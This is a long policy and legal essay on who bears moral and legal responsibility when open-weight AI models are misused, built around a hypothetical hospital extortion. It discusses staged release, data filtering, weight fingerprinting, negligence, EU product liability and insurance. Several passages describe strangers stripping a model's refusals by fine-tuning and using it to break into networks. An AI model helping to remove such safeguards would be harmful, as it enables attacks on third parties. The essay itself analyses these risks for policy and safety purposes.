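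Z.ai did a short version of this with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026, gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. Concordia wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so Wagner was not a disinterested observer, but Z.ai's practice did change. A year earlier, the documentation for its GLM-4.5 had mentioned none of the precautions Casper and colleagues looked for.

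A two-week head start is long enough to repair some software, but it doesn't help with flaws discovered afterwards. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, starting from security fixes published in September and October, after the weights were released.

Staging also protects people only if the developer is willing to stop. The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full if even maliciously altered versions would pose acceptable risk. It should restrict or stage the release of a yellow model and suspend the release of a red one. Özcan and colleagues likewise want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Thinking Machines agrees that the stages need not end in publication, but it has not yet said what evidence would make it stop.

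### Tracing copies

A developer can mark its weights before release so that investigators can later recognise a copy. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights and judge whether one descends from the other. In the hospital example, investigators who obtained the criminal's copy might show that it came from the six-person company's model, and that the company's model came from the laboratory's, but this would not tell them who the criminal was.

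Current marks often fail because honest users can erase them through routine changes, and misusers can erase them deliberately. Comparing two models takes little computing power, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a whole site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. The UK AI Security Institute likens tracing to fingerprinting, which helps detectives even though burglars can wear gloves. In theory, a developer could also prove cryptographically that it left certain data out of training, but for large models the calculation would take far too much computing power.

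### What the precautions cost

Filtering the training data would add an affordable $4,300 to $8,600 to a training cost of $23,000 to $47,000, at the same rental rates as before. O'Brien and colleagues ran their full filter on 80 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, compared with about 15,600 for a training run. Measured in operations, the filter's share is much smaller, at 0.83% of the compute for training one model. A later developer can start from the code they published.

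Testing is where size matters most. Suppose a developer has to build its own collection of expert questions and documents on dangerous subjects, at the $200,000 that the existing one cost. Writing such questions takes the same specialists whatever the size of the model:

- with a training budget of $150,000: 200,000 ÷ 150,000 = 133%
- with a training budget of $100 million: 200,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.2%

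A rule that required every developer to do this would more than double the small developer's costs but barely change the large one's. If both can use an existing collection, the small developer's added cost falls sharply. O'Brien and colleagues ran four versions of their fine-tuning attack. Even if each took the full 17 hours on two chips, all four would cost $200 to $400, or less than 0.3% of the small developer's budget.

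But cheap tests can mislead. On the public biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and they had to discard almost a third of the questions because three other models could answer them from the answer choices alone. More realistic tests cost more. Epoch AI's Firefox experiments cost over $100,000, which would have used up two-thirds of the small developer's budget. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests that researchers publish how informative and how burdensome each test is, so that a regulator can choose the least burdensome of several equally informative tests.

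Staged release can also be expensive, because a developer that offers its model as a service has to pay for inference and for staff to monitor the traffic. A small developer can instead send the weights privately to a few testers and wait for their feedback. This mainly takes time, though the testers could leak the weights.

### Companies that only fine-tune

A company that starts from someone else's model cannot filter the data that model learned from. It can screen the data it adds and choose a base model whose developer filtered the original data. *Deep Ignorance* found that training a filtered model on unrelated text did not bring back the missing knowledge, so the company should normally be able to adapt such a model without undoing the protection.

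A company may also be able to influence the model's behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding training text that portrays AI systems favourably, and reports that doing so only in the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit. A company could apply this to an existing base model. The model would behave better but keep all its knowledge, so someone who wanted to misuse it could presumably train the good behaviour away.

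None of this would have helped the six-person company much. It could hardly screen security reports out of its data, since the model was meant to learn from them. But its customers wanted to test their own networks, so a simple precaution would have been to give them the model privately instead of publishing it.

### Who should take which precautions

A large developer near the frontier can reasonably be expected to do nearly everything described here: filter out dangerous knowledge that can be separated from the rest, such as risky biology; train the model on the dangerous subject as an attacker would, then test it; give outsiders full access before release; and release in stages. The cost is small next to its training budget, and no one else can do most of this work. It should also decide deliberately whether to train a model in hacking, rather than treat the resulting ability as a surprise.

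Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures for models well below the frontier, which is right for most small developers. These developers can use published filters, run public tests on an altered copy of the model, and record the model's origin and known faults in its model card. But a small model built for a dangerous speciality, such as designing viral proteins, needs much more care than its general ability suggests.

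When a company modifies an existing model, its precautions should depend more on the skill it adds than on the computing power it uses. A company that teaches a model to write in Welsh should check that the model still refuses harmful requests. If the new skill is breaking into networks, the company should test the model by trying to misuse it, or keep it private, even if the training cost only a few thousand dollars.

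Governments are best placed to pay for shared tests, because one good collection can serve hundreds of developers that couldn't afford their own. They could also test the most capable models before release. CAISI took about three weeks to test GLM-5.2, and Z.ai chose to hold back the weights of its next model for almost as long. Nobody can promise that every copy of a model will stay safe, even with great care. Whether that excuses a developer who released the model anyway is a moral question that can't be settled by testing.

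## Whether the original developer is responsible for what others do

Some developers think that only the misuser is to blame for misuse. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, in *When AI Moves Downstream*, discuss a 2022 study of people who built open-source software for making deepfakes. Some of them said that their licence prevented them from controlling users, that someone else would have built the software anyway, or that a tool's ethics are up to whoever uses it. Reasons like these add up to an argument:

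1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Once the weights are public, the original developer controls nothing that anyone does with them and cannot foresee particular crimes.
3. The misuser chose freely to commit the crime.
4. So the misuser is responsible and the developer is not.

The argument's opening claim is widely accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility require some control over the outcome, as well as knowledge and freedom. The argument is harder to defend when it applies these conditions to a developer.

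### Control before and after release

A developer has little or no control over a model after release. But people can lack control at the moment of harm because of something they chose earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, yet he could have chosen to drink less. Likewise, the developer of an open-weight model chose to publish it when it could have tested the model further or kept it private. The deepfake developers had themselves chosen the licence that they said prevented them from acting.

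In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026), the founder of Drupal, a free system for publishing websites, describes himself as "firmly in the open-weights camp". But he grants that once someone publishes a model that makes catastrophes far easier to cause, nobody may be able to control it again.

Another excuse is that someone else would have done it anyway. *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that if one fire burns down a house shortly before another would have reached it, the first fire still destroyed the house. Similarly, a developer whose model was used in a crime contributed to that crime, even if the criminal could have used another model. The availability of other models matters more to whether publishing was wrong. Withholding model C in the earlier table would have prevented only $1 million to $3 million of harm, which makes its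 release easier to defend.

### Foreseeing a kind of misuse

We blame someone who leaves broken glass on a beach even though he doesn't know whose foot it will cut. Likewise, the laboratory in the hospital example is not excused just because it could not have known which hospital someone would attack, or when. It had trained its model to refuse requests for help with crime, so it clearly expected some people to ask. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found many warnings about deliberate misuse in developers' own documentation, about 63% of them concerning harmful or offensive content. Most were a few bullet points, which shows that developers were aware of the risk but not that they had studied it carefully.

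What a developer can foresee changes as people gain experience. The programmer of an early computer worm released it as an experiment, and it copied itself much faster than he expected. Philosophers have debated whether he was negligent, but a programmer who released a worm today could not offer the same excuse. Similarly, a developer in 2024 could cite Kapoor and colleagues, who saw little added danger in using open models to search for software flaws. After the Firefox experiments, the developer of a model as skilled as GLM-5.3 cannot rely on that assessment.

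Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2019) argue in *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software* that each further product built on a piece of software makes the software's eventual uses harder to predict, so the first developer is less responsible for them. This is right about skills that other people add, but less convincing about skills the original model already had, because its developer could have tested for them.

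### When somebody else chooses freely

The philosopher Alan Gewirth took the strictest view of free choice. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Philosopher's Corner*, he held that each person is solely responsible for her own acts, even if another person's conduct prompted them. If a woman kills her husband's lover, she alone is responsible, although his affair provoked the killing. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré similarly held that when a second person freely, deliberately and knowingly exploits a situation that the first created, the first is normally relieved of criminal responsibility. The view is appealing because it holds adults responsible for what they do, and without something like it, a knife maker would have to answer for every stabbing.

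The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that the important question is how expectable the later act was. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) argues that his approach explains court decisions better than Hart and Honoré's. In its account of his view, the more expectable an act is, even a voluntary one, the less it separates the earlier person from the result. But if the later person needed only the slightest push, the act is mostly his own.

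A criminal who already wanted to extort money from hospitals needed no encouragement from the laboratory that released the open weights, so his free choice reduces the laboratory's responsibility. But the laboratory is still partly responsible, because when anyone can download a model that is good at breaking into networks, it is highly predictable that somebody will use it for that.

Blaming one person for a harm does not automatically reduce the blame another deserves. Suppose a locksmith cuts a key to a stranger's house for a man who has said he means to rob it. The burglar is fully to blame, and the locksmith is still seriously to blame for helping him. A developer knows far less about any one user than this locksmith knows about his customer, which is a good reason to blame the developer less. But that reason rests on what the developer knew, not on the user's free choice, since the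 burglar also chose freely.

The argument therefore fails as a general excuse, though it does show that the developer is responsible not for the criminal's attack but for having published this model with these precautions, given what it knew or should have known.

### Matching responsibility to control and knowledge

Buytaert similarly thinks responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choice, which often means several people at once. Besides the developer's decision to release a model, he stresses the product builder's decisions about what a system can access and which actions need a person's approval. He says the Drupal project is not responsible for a fraudulent website merely because the owner used its code. But the project does control how it handles reports of security flaws, so it keeps them private while it prepares a fix and then tells site owners to upgrade. He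 thinks governments should assign each party duties based on what it controls, and block publication only in exceptional cases.

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, wants legal duties to reflect each party's "actual knowledge and control", and objects to rules that broadly require developers to monitor what others do. His example is a 2025 Californian law that required providers of operating systems to ask for users' ages when they set up an account. The rule suits Apple or Microsoft, but volunteers maintain some versions of Linux, a free operating system, and these versions may have no central accounts. Legislators later revised the law to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, change and share it.

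Slater does not want open developers exempt from regulation. Neither does Atkinson (2025), a former in-house lawyer at the non-profit Ai2, which publishes open-source models. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, he argues that openness benefits research but does not make otherwise unlawful or harmful conduct acceptable.

Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that a developer's lack of control over users *increases* its responsibility. Wolf and colleagues had earlier imagined a professor who writes software to show a class of security professionals how a recent attack worked. He is less responsible if he restricts it to the class than if he carelessly posts it on an open website. This seems to contradict Buytaert and Slater, but the two views can be reconciled because they apply at different times. A developer that is about to give up control should take more care before release, because it can't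 correct mistakes later, but nobody should expect it to watch over copies it cannot see once they are released.

Slater's phrase "actual knowledge" also needs qualifying because, taken literally, it would favour a developer that never tested its model over one that tested it and found a danger. A better standard would cover both what a developer knew and what it could have found out with reasonable effort.

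Tech Policy Press' *How to Regulate Unsecured Open-Source AI* proposes a much stricter rule, under which developers could release the more powerful models only after demonstrating that nobody can repurpose them to cause harm. Enough training can undo any model's safeguards, so hardly any capable model could pass this test, even one that added very little to what criminals already had.

### When nobody is left to answer

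The strongest objection to shared responsibility is that it can leave nobody answerable, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* quotes a definition in which a group can reasonably be held responsible for an outcome but none of its members can. TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands* gives an example in which a new material for firefighters' clothing turns out to cause cancer on contact with washing powder, and a cleaner dies. Four people, including the fire brigade's director and the man in charge of cleaning, contributed to the death, yet none of them seems individually responsible.

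Blame is usually harder to assign in real cases, because several people have done something slightly wrong. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients, three of whom died. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a confusing display and slow responses to earlier accidents, but they found it hard to blame any single person because each mistake might not have been fatal without the others.

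When several parties develop and modify an open-weight model, each can blame someone else for its misuse. The laboratory can say that a stranger removed its safeguards, and the company can say that its version still refused criminal requests. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) describes this problem in large organisations, where many people contribute to each decision. Those organisations have managers who can assign tasks and demand explanations, but nobody manages the people who download, alter and republish a model.

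The objection is powerful if duties are worked out only after the harm, but weaker if each party had a definite duty beforehand. If the laboratory had to test an altered copy and the company had to test the skill it added, an investigator could check each of them separately, and one party's failure would not excuse the other's. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that people tend to stop looking for who is liable once they have found someone to pay, whereas accountability applies to everyone connected with the outcome.

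Even if everyone fulfills definite duties, harm may still occur, and holding an anonymous stranger responsible does little for the victim. People also tend to blame whoever was closest to an accident, even if that person had little control over it, a problem the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone." In the hospital example, the blame could fall on the six-person company, which is closer to the attack than the laboratory is and much easier to find than the criminal.

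### A publishing system, a fertiliser and a pacemaker hijacker

How much care suppliers owe depends on what they supply. Drupal is a general tool. Fraudsters gain little from it that they couldn't get from a rival, and its makers could hardly stop them without hampering everyone else. People who defend AI developers often have this kind of tool in mind. *How the U.S. One Big Beautiful Bill Will Shape AI Regulation*, for example, likens a vetoed California bill on frontier AI safety to holding a hammer maker liable for what people do with hammers. But makers of general tools can still bear some responsibility for misuse. Wolf and colleagues would not blame a paint supplier for a racist sign, but they might blame it for large-scale graffiti if one of its spray paints proved especially useful for that and it did nothing to discourage the use.

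Ammonium nitrate fertiliser is a harder case, because it feeds crops but has also been used in bombs. We expect a dealer to check who is buying it and to question odd orders, even though he doesn't want a bombing and nearly all his customers are farmers. AI Frontiers counts fertiliser vendors among those who can help prevent catastrophes, alongside model developers. A developer that publishes weights has a harder task than the dealer, because it cannot vet people who get their copies from someone else, and the copies never run out. It has to build its precautions into the model itself, much as a manufacturer can mix ground limestone into fertiliser to make it harder to detonate.

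The original developer's responsibility is clearest when a tool is made for one unlawful purpose. Grodzinsky and colleagues imagine a programmer who writes software to take control of heart pacemakers without authorisation. They hold that programmer directly culpable for the deaths if someone else builds the software into a program that kills people. AI Frontiers supports keeping models open by default, but accepts restrictions on technology designed for unlawful misuse or with no other plausible application. Williams and colleagues cite a British bill that would make it a crime to optimise a model for producing sexual images of children.

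Most open-weight models resemble Drupal, a general tool. A model becomes more like the fertiliser when it gives criminals substantial help they could not easily get elsewhere, and its developer knows this or would know after reasonable testing. GLM-5.3 probably met that description in August 2026, and Z.ai evidently saw a danger, since it gave security partners two weeks' head start. A model can become more like Drupal again once equally capable models are common or defenders have repaired the flaws it exploits.

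The developer of a general-purpose model has less of an excuse for its misuse than the maker of a hammer, because a mostly harmless model can still contain one very dangerous skill. Fine-tuning can also turn a general model into a single-purpose tool. If someone trains an open image model to make sexual pictures of a particular woman without her consent, that person, rather than the original developer, is to blame for making the tool.

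### The hospital example again

In the hospital example, the criminal is fully to blame for the attack. The stranger is also seriously to blame. He did not intend a crime, but he took a model trained to find weak points in networks, removed its refusals and offered it to everyone. Honest defenders do sometimes need a model that doesn't refuse, but he did nothing to limit access to them.

The six-person company's model is like fertiliser in that it has legitimate uses but can also be misused. The company deserves some blame because it published the model when it could have shared it privately with its customers. Before publishing, it tested only whether the model refused harmful requests, even though other people could remove those refusals.

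Whether the laboratory deserves blame depends on facts that the example leaves open. If it tested an altered copy thoroughly and found that the model added little to what was already public, it should have to explain its decision but does not deserve blame. If it tested nothing, it was careless. But it would be less to blame for this attack if the dangerous skill came from the company's later training, so that tests would have found nothing.

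Suppose the company knew of the danger because, before publication, one of its six employees had removed the refusals from a copy of the model, used it to break into a practice network and told the others. If they published anyway, the company was reckless rather than careless, and is much more to blame. The laboratory's responsibility does not change, because it made the same decision with the same knowledge in both cases.

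If the company removed the safeguards itself and published the result, it would be responsible for both the model's skill and the missing safeguards. It could not say that someone else had made the model dangerous, and it would be more to blame than anyone except the criminal. Removing the refusals for a few vetted customers, on machines the company monitored, would be much easier to defend.

Finally, suppose the company could not have known. It can't claim this merely because it didn't look, since the stranger needed only a weekend to remove the safeguards and the company could have tried the same. Suppose it did remove them, tested the altered copy carefully and found nothing alarming, because the laboratory had hidden a flaw that made the model far more dangerous than it appeared. Then the company is blameless and the laboratory is seriously to blame. But if the laboratory could not have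 known of the flaw either, only the stranger and the criminal are to blame. The police have found neither of them, and the hospital has not recovered its $20 million.

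## Liability law, and developers who cannot pay

The hospital can't sue people nobody has found, so to recover its $20 million it would have to sue the laboratory or the six-person company. It could claim that the defendant was negligent, meaning careless, or that the model was a defective product. Both claims belong to tort law, which lets people recover money for harm even if they had no contract with whoever caused it. In the United States, tort law comes mostly from judges' decisions in earlier cases, and courts have only recently begun to hear cases about AI models.

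### Negligence

A claimant in negligence has to prove four things:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed her reasonable care.
- **Breach:** the defendant took less care than that.
- **Causation:** the lack of care led to the harm.
- **Damage:** the harm is of a kind that the law compensates.

People ordinarily owe a duty to anyone their conduct puts at risk of physical harm, even if a criminal would inflict that harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 case in which Florida's supreme court held that whoever keeps anthrax must guard it against thieves who might use it to kill. But courts make exceptions for ordinary commerce. A car dealer, for example, need not check that a customer has a valid driving licence. The laboratory would argue that a general-purpose model is more like a car than like anthrax. Ramakrishnan rejects the view, held by some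 in the industry, that developers owe no duty over misuse, but he thinks courts may need to limit the duty because nobody can foresee or insure against every use of such a versatile model. This argument is weaker for the company, which trained its model in one risky skill.

On breach, a developer may argue that publishing a model without permanent safeguards cannot be careless when nobody knows how to make them. Nobel and colleagues list this among the defences that may protect developers who publish dangerous weights. But courts can find that releasing a product at all was careless. Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. The hospital could make a good case on breach against the company, which never tested a copy without refusals. Its case against the laboratory depends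 on whether the laboratory ran such a test.

Causation is much harder to establish, because the hospital must prove that the criminal used this model. If he had used an online service, its logs might provide evidence, but he ran his own copy, and the police don't have his machine. As Ramakrishnan points out, the rule therefore rewards a developer for choosing the riskier way to release a model.

The hospital must also show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the harm. If the laboratory skipped a test, the hospital must show that the result would have persuaded the laboratory to withhold the model, and that the criminal would then have failed with a different one. Courts sometimes relax this requirement. In a 1998 case, the American judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident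 happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

Courts have also occasionally relaxed the requirement to identify the product. In 1980 California's supreme court let women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, seek damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because the women could not tell which company had made the pills. The pills were practically identical, but this approach is poorly suited to AI models because their skills and safeguards differ and nobody knows how many criminals use each one.

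The criminal's free choice is less of an obstacle to liability. Under a widely cited American rule, a crime does not free someone who acted carelessly beforehand from liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct careless.

The hospital would have trouble showing damage because courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence. It would have to persuade the court that locking its records damaged its property. A patient whose illness worsened after the hospital cancelled her operation has a physical injury, but she must also prove that the cancellation caused it.

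The hospital's claim against the laboratory is therefore weakest on causation, because even if the hospital could trace the criminal's copy, the company had added the skill and the stranger had removed the refusals. Against the company, the hospital would have most difficulty proving which model the criminal used. Open-source licences almost always disclaim liability, but that doesn't help either defendant much because the hospital never agreed to one.

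Some scholars, including the law professor Gabriel Weil, favour strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model does and victims need not prove carelessness. Weil argues that negligence law deals only with precautions, so it cannot make a developer liable for releasing a model whose dangers nobody knows how to prevent. Ramakrishnan responds by citing rulings like the one on harmful drugs. He also imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Under general strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft.

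His wider objection is that strict liability would lead developers to hold back useful models, because they would pay for all the harm their models do while most of the benefit goes to other people. Weil would correct this with subsidies, but a government would struggle to calculate the right subsidy for each use of a general-purpose model. The objection is especially strong for open-weight developers, since many earn nothing when people use their models.

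### Defective products

American product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products, in some cases without proof of carelessness. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed a lawsuit over a user's suicide to go ahead, and in that ruling it said that Character.AI's chatbots were products.

Product liability is also hard to apply to published weights, because it covers only sales and other commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks that it might cover a company that publishes weights to promote the rest of its business, but almost certainly not a release without any commercial motive. Courts could extend it to products given away for free, but because it applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, a hobbyist who built a free application on the model could then also be liable for the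 model's faults.

The claimant must also show a defect. American courts often weigh a design's risks against its benefits and consider whether a safer design was feasible. For a model that helps with biological weapons, a claimant could point to filtering the training data as a safer design. O'Brien and colleagues found that such filtering did no noticeable harm to general ability. The company's model is harder to call defective, because it found weak points in networks, as its customers wanted, and a stranger could have removed any refusals built into it. The mistake was offering it to everyone, which negligence law addresses more directly.

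### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability law and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. Software counts as a product whether people run it on their own machines or over the internet, and anyone who develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The definition of a product does not mention model weights. Weights published with the code to run them probably count as software, but a court might regard a bare file of numbers as information, which is not a product under the directive.

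The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading software to an open repository is not commercial in itself, and supply by a non-profit organisation generally isn't either. Charging a price is commercial. Asking for personal data is too, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. A business can also supply a product commercially without charging for it. The Swiss group behind Apertus is therefore probably exempt, but a company that publishes weights to win customers for its paid services probably isn't. The licence matters less than one might expect, since the directive covers even ordinary software only if it is supplied commercially.

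If a company builds exempt software into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in that software and the volunteers who wrote it are not. If the software came from another business, the injured person can claim the full amount from either business. The company may agree by contract not to reclaim its costs from a small supplier, but the injured person can still sue that supplier.

A company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it becomes liable as a manufacturer. Unless other safety rules set a different test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance or purpose in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates or increases a danger. So if the laboratory had foreseen in its risk assessment that someone would train its model in hacking, the company's change might not count as substantial.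 The company would still be a manufacturer if it published the model under its own name.

Even so, the hospital could not recover any of its $20 million under the directive, because only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that companies that sell AI agents under their own brand are likewise liable without fault for injuries but not for money the agent loses.

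The patient whose operation was cancelled could claim compensation only if the model was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A criminal's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective product, but the directive's example is someone who exploits a security flaw in the product itself. It is much less clear that a model is defective because a criminal used it to harm someone else. The patient's best hope would be to show that the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, because the court would then presume a defect unless the company proved otherwise. The court could also order the company to disclose its test records.

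Each member state must pass its own law to carry out the directive, and the deadline is also 9 December. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. People generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company, so where a national law is late, they may have to use the old rules for a while.

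The EU has no equivalent law on negligence. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules discuss the gaps this left. The centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagree about new rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

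### Whether people who give models away should be liable

The law professor Bryan Choi thinks people who give software away should have to take the same care as anyone else. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), he argues that excusing open-source AI revives charitable immunity, a discredited rule that protected charities from lawsuits over their carelessness. A charity's good intentions do not make its mistakes less harmful, and he sees no reason to treat a donated model differently. Immunity is even harder to justify when the victim is a stranger. A charity could at least argue that the people it helped had accepted its gift, but the hospital accepted nothing from the laboratory or the company.

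Choi's *Tainted Source Code* (2025) compares donated code with donated food and blood. Under ordinary tort law, it makes no difference that the food was a gift. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. A 1996 American law, for example, protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they were grossly negligent or meant to do harm.

Critics usually reply that liability would drive out volunteers and small teams. Nobel and colleagues point out that such developers lack the money and insurance to survive a lawsuit, so a blunt rule could leave the field to large companies. AI Frontiers adds that a developer with no control over copies of its model cannot predict its liability. Choi can answer that he asks only for reasonable care, which requires little for a harmless model. But a careful developer may still have to pay lawyers to prove that it was careful,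 and someone who earns nothing from a release has little reason to risk even a small chance of that expense.

Choi is right that generosity should not excuse carelessness, and the reply is right about the cost of lawsuits. A sensible compromise, modeled on the food law, would make small non-commercial developers liable only for gross negligence. A company that gives weights away to help its business does not need this protection. The EU's exclusion removes only liability without fault, so member states can still hold a careless volunteer liable under their own negligence laws.

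### Criminal law

Criminal courts can punish a developer even when no victim can afford to sue, but serious offences usually require intent or knowledge. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offence covering AI tools made or adapted to produce sexual images of children. Anyone who made, adapted, possessed or supplied such a tool could face up to five years in prison. The offence depends on the tool's purpose, so it is not aimed at developers of general image models.

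In the United States, the Tornado Cash case tested whether a developer of open-source software can be criminally liable for what its users do. Tornado Cash mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace payments, and North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted one of its developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to evade sanctions.

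The verdict is a poor guide to the legal position of a laboratory that only publishes weights, because prosecutors argued that Storm and his partners had run a business, with a website that made the software easy to use, and had profited from it. A jury's verdict also does not bind other courts. In the hospital example, neither the laboratory nor the company wanted anyone to commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have little to charge them with.

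### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose the hospital wins its case against the company after all. The company has $1 million, so the hospital still loses at least $19 million. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone who cannot pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent it.

Take a release with a 10% chance of causing $500 million of harm, which makes the expected harm $50 million. Careful testing and restrictions would cost $2 million and reduce the chance to 1%, so they would prevent $45 million of expected harm. Any developer ought to take that precaution or not publish. But a developer can never pay more than it owns:

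| Developer's assets | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| $100 million | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $5 million | $45 million |

The $2 million precaution pays for itself only if the developer has more than about $22 million. A developer with $1 million could not afford it, so it ought to keep the model private. But it gains by publishing if it expects the release to bring in more than $100,000 of business. It also has little reason to buy insurance, because most of the premium would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

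A negligence rule helps some developers, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes no damages. Ramakrishnan gives an example with a developer worth $5 billion and a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. The last two columns show the cost of each safety programme plus the damages the developer should expect to pay. The negligence column assumes that courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care.

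| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total under strict liability | Total under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

The developer would choose the basic programme under strict liability and the advanced one under negligence. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also encourage the comprehensive programme, which is the best one for society. On his figures, though, if a court required the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to choose the basic one and risk a lawsuit, because that would cost $60 million instead of $200 million. Negligence gives even less incentive to the developer with $1 million, which would save only $100,000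 by spending $2 million.

### Insurance

Governments could require developers to buy insurance before they publish, as most countries require of drivers. An insurer that understood the risk would charge at least $50 million to cover the release described above, or at least $5 million if the developer took the precaution. The developer with $1 million could not pay either premium, so it would not publish.

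That is a good result if the model is worth little to the public. But if the model would bring other people $20 million of benefits, publishing it with the precaution would do more good than harm. The requirement would still prevent publication, because the developer cannot collect the $20 million from users who download the model for free. Limiting the compulsory cover to $10 million would lower the premium to $1 million without the precaution and $100,000 with it. But the precaution would then save only $900,000 in premiums, less than half its cost, so the insurer would have to make it a condition of cover.

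Insurance would work better for ordinary models. If a model for translating Welsh has one chance in 100,000 of causing a $10 million loss, the fair premium is $100 plus the insurer's costs. But insurers would need to know that the chance is so small, and they have little experience of such claims. According to an essay on the American legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, AI companies may be unable to find liability insurance at all. The richest could cover their own losses, but new competitors might not be able to.

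### Funders and hosts

The law could instead make someone richer pay, such as the developer's funders. The foundation that donated Marin's computing power would then have a strong reason to insist on careful tests, but an even stronger reason to give its money to something else. An investor who expects a large profit might accept the risk, so this rule would discourage charitable projects more than commercial ones. Liability for funders makes the most sense when the funder controls the release, for example when a large company sets up a small one to publish a model it doesn't want to publish itself.

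Nobel and colleagues suggest that courts could hold hosts liable for misuse that they could have foreseen and prevented, but warn that this might discourage hosts from providing an essential service. This is a real danger because a host earns so little from each model. Suppose it earns $50 a year from storing one and faces a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a $10 million claim. Such claims would cost it an average of $100 a year, so it would delete the model even if thousands of people found it useful. Limiting liability to models that the host knew were dangerous would avoid most of this problem.

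### Safety rules before release

A safety rule applies before anyone suffers harm, so it does not depend on whether the developer could pay for a disaster. If the law requires a $2 million precaution, a developer with $1 million has to find the money or keep the model private. Shavell argued in 1984 that such rules are useful when people who cause harm could not pay for it or might escape a lawsuit. Both conditions are common with open-weight models.

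Advance rules also address a weakness of liability that affects rich and poor developers alike. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from looking for dangers, because the results may later help a claimant prove that they knew of them. A developer that is required to test for dangers cannot protect itself by staying ignorant. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and that AI needs regulation in advance. Even AI Frontiers, which opposes broad liability, says that governments could, if necessary, require outside tests of frontier models before release.

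But the regulator has to know which precautions are worth requiring, whereas liability leaves that decision to developers, who know their models better. Fines also have the same judgment-proof problem, since a company with $1 million cannot pay a fine of $10 million. The regulator therefore needs other penalties, such as orders to stop publication or personal penalties for the people in charge.

### Developers whom courts cannot reach

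Insurance requirements and safety rules do little about a developer who is anonymous or abroad. The stranger in the example used a false name, so nobody can serve him with court papers. A foreign company is easier to identify, but an American court needs a sufficient connection between the defendant and the place where the court sits, and offering a free download worldwide may not be enough. Even if the hospital won, it would have to find property that the company owned in the United States or persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

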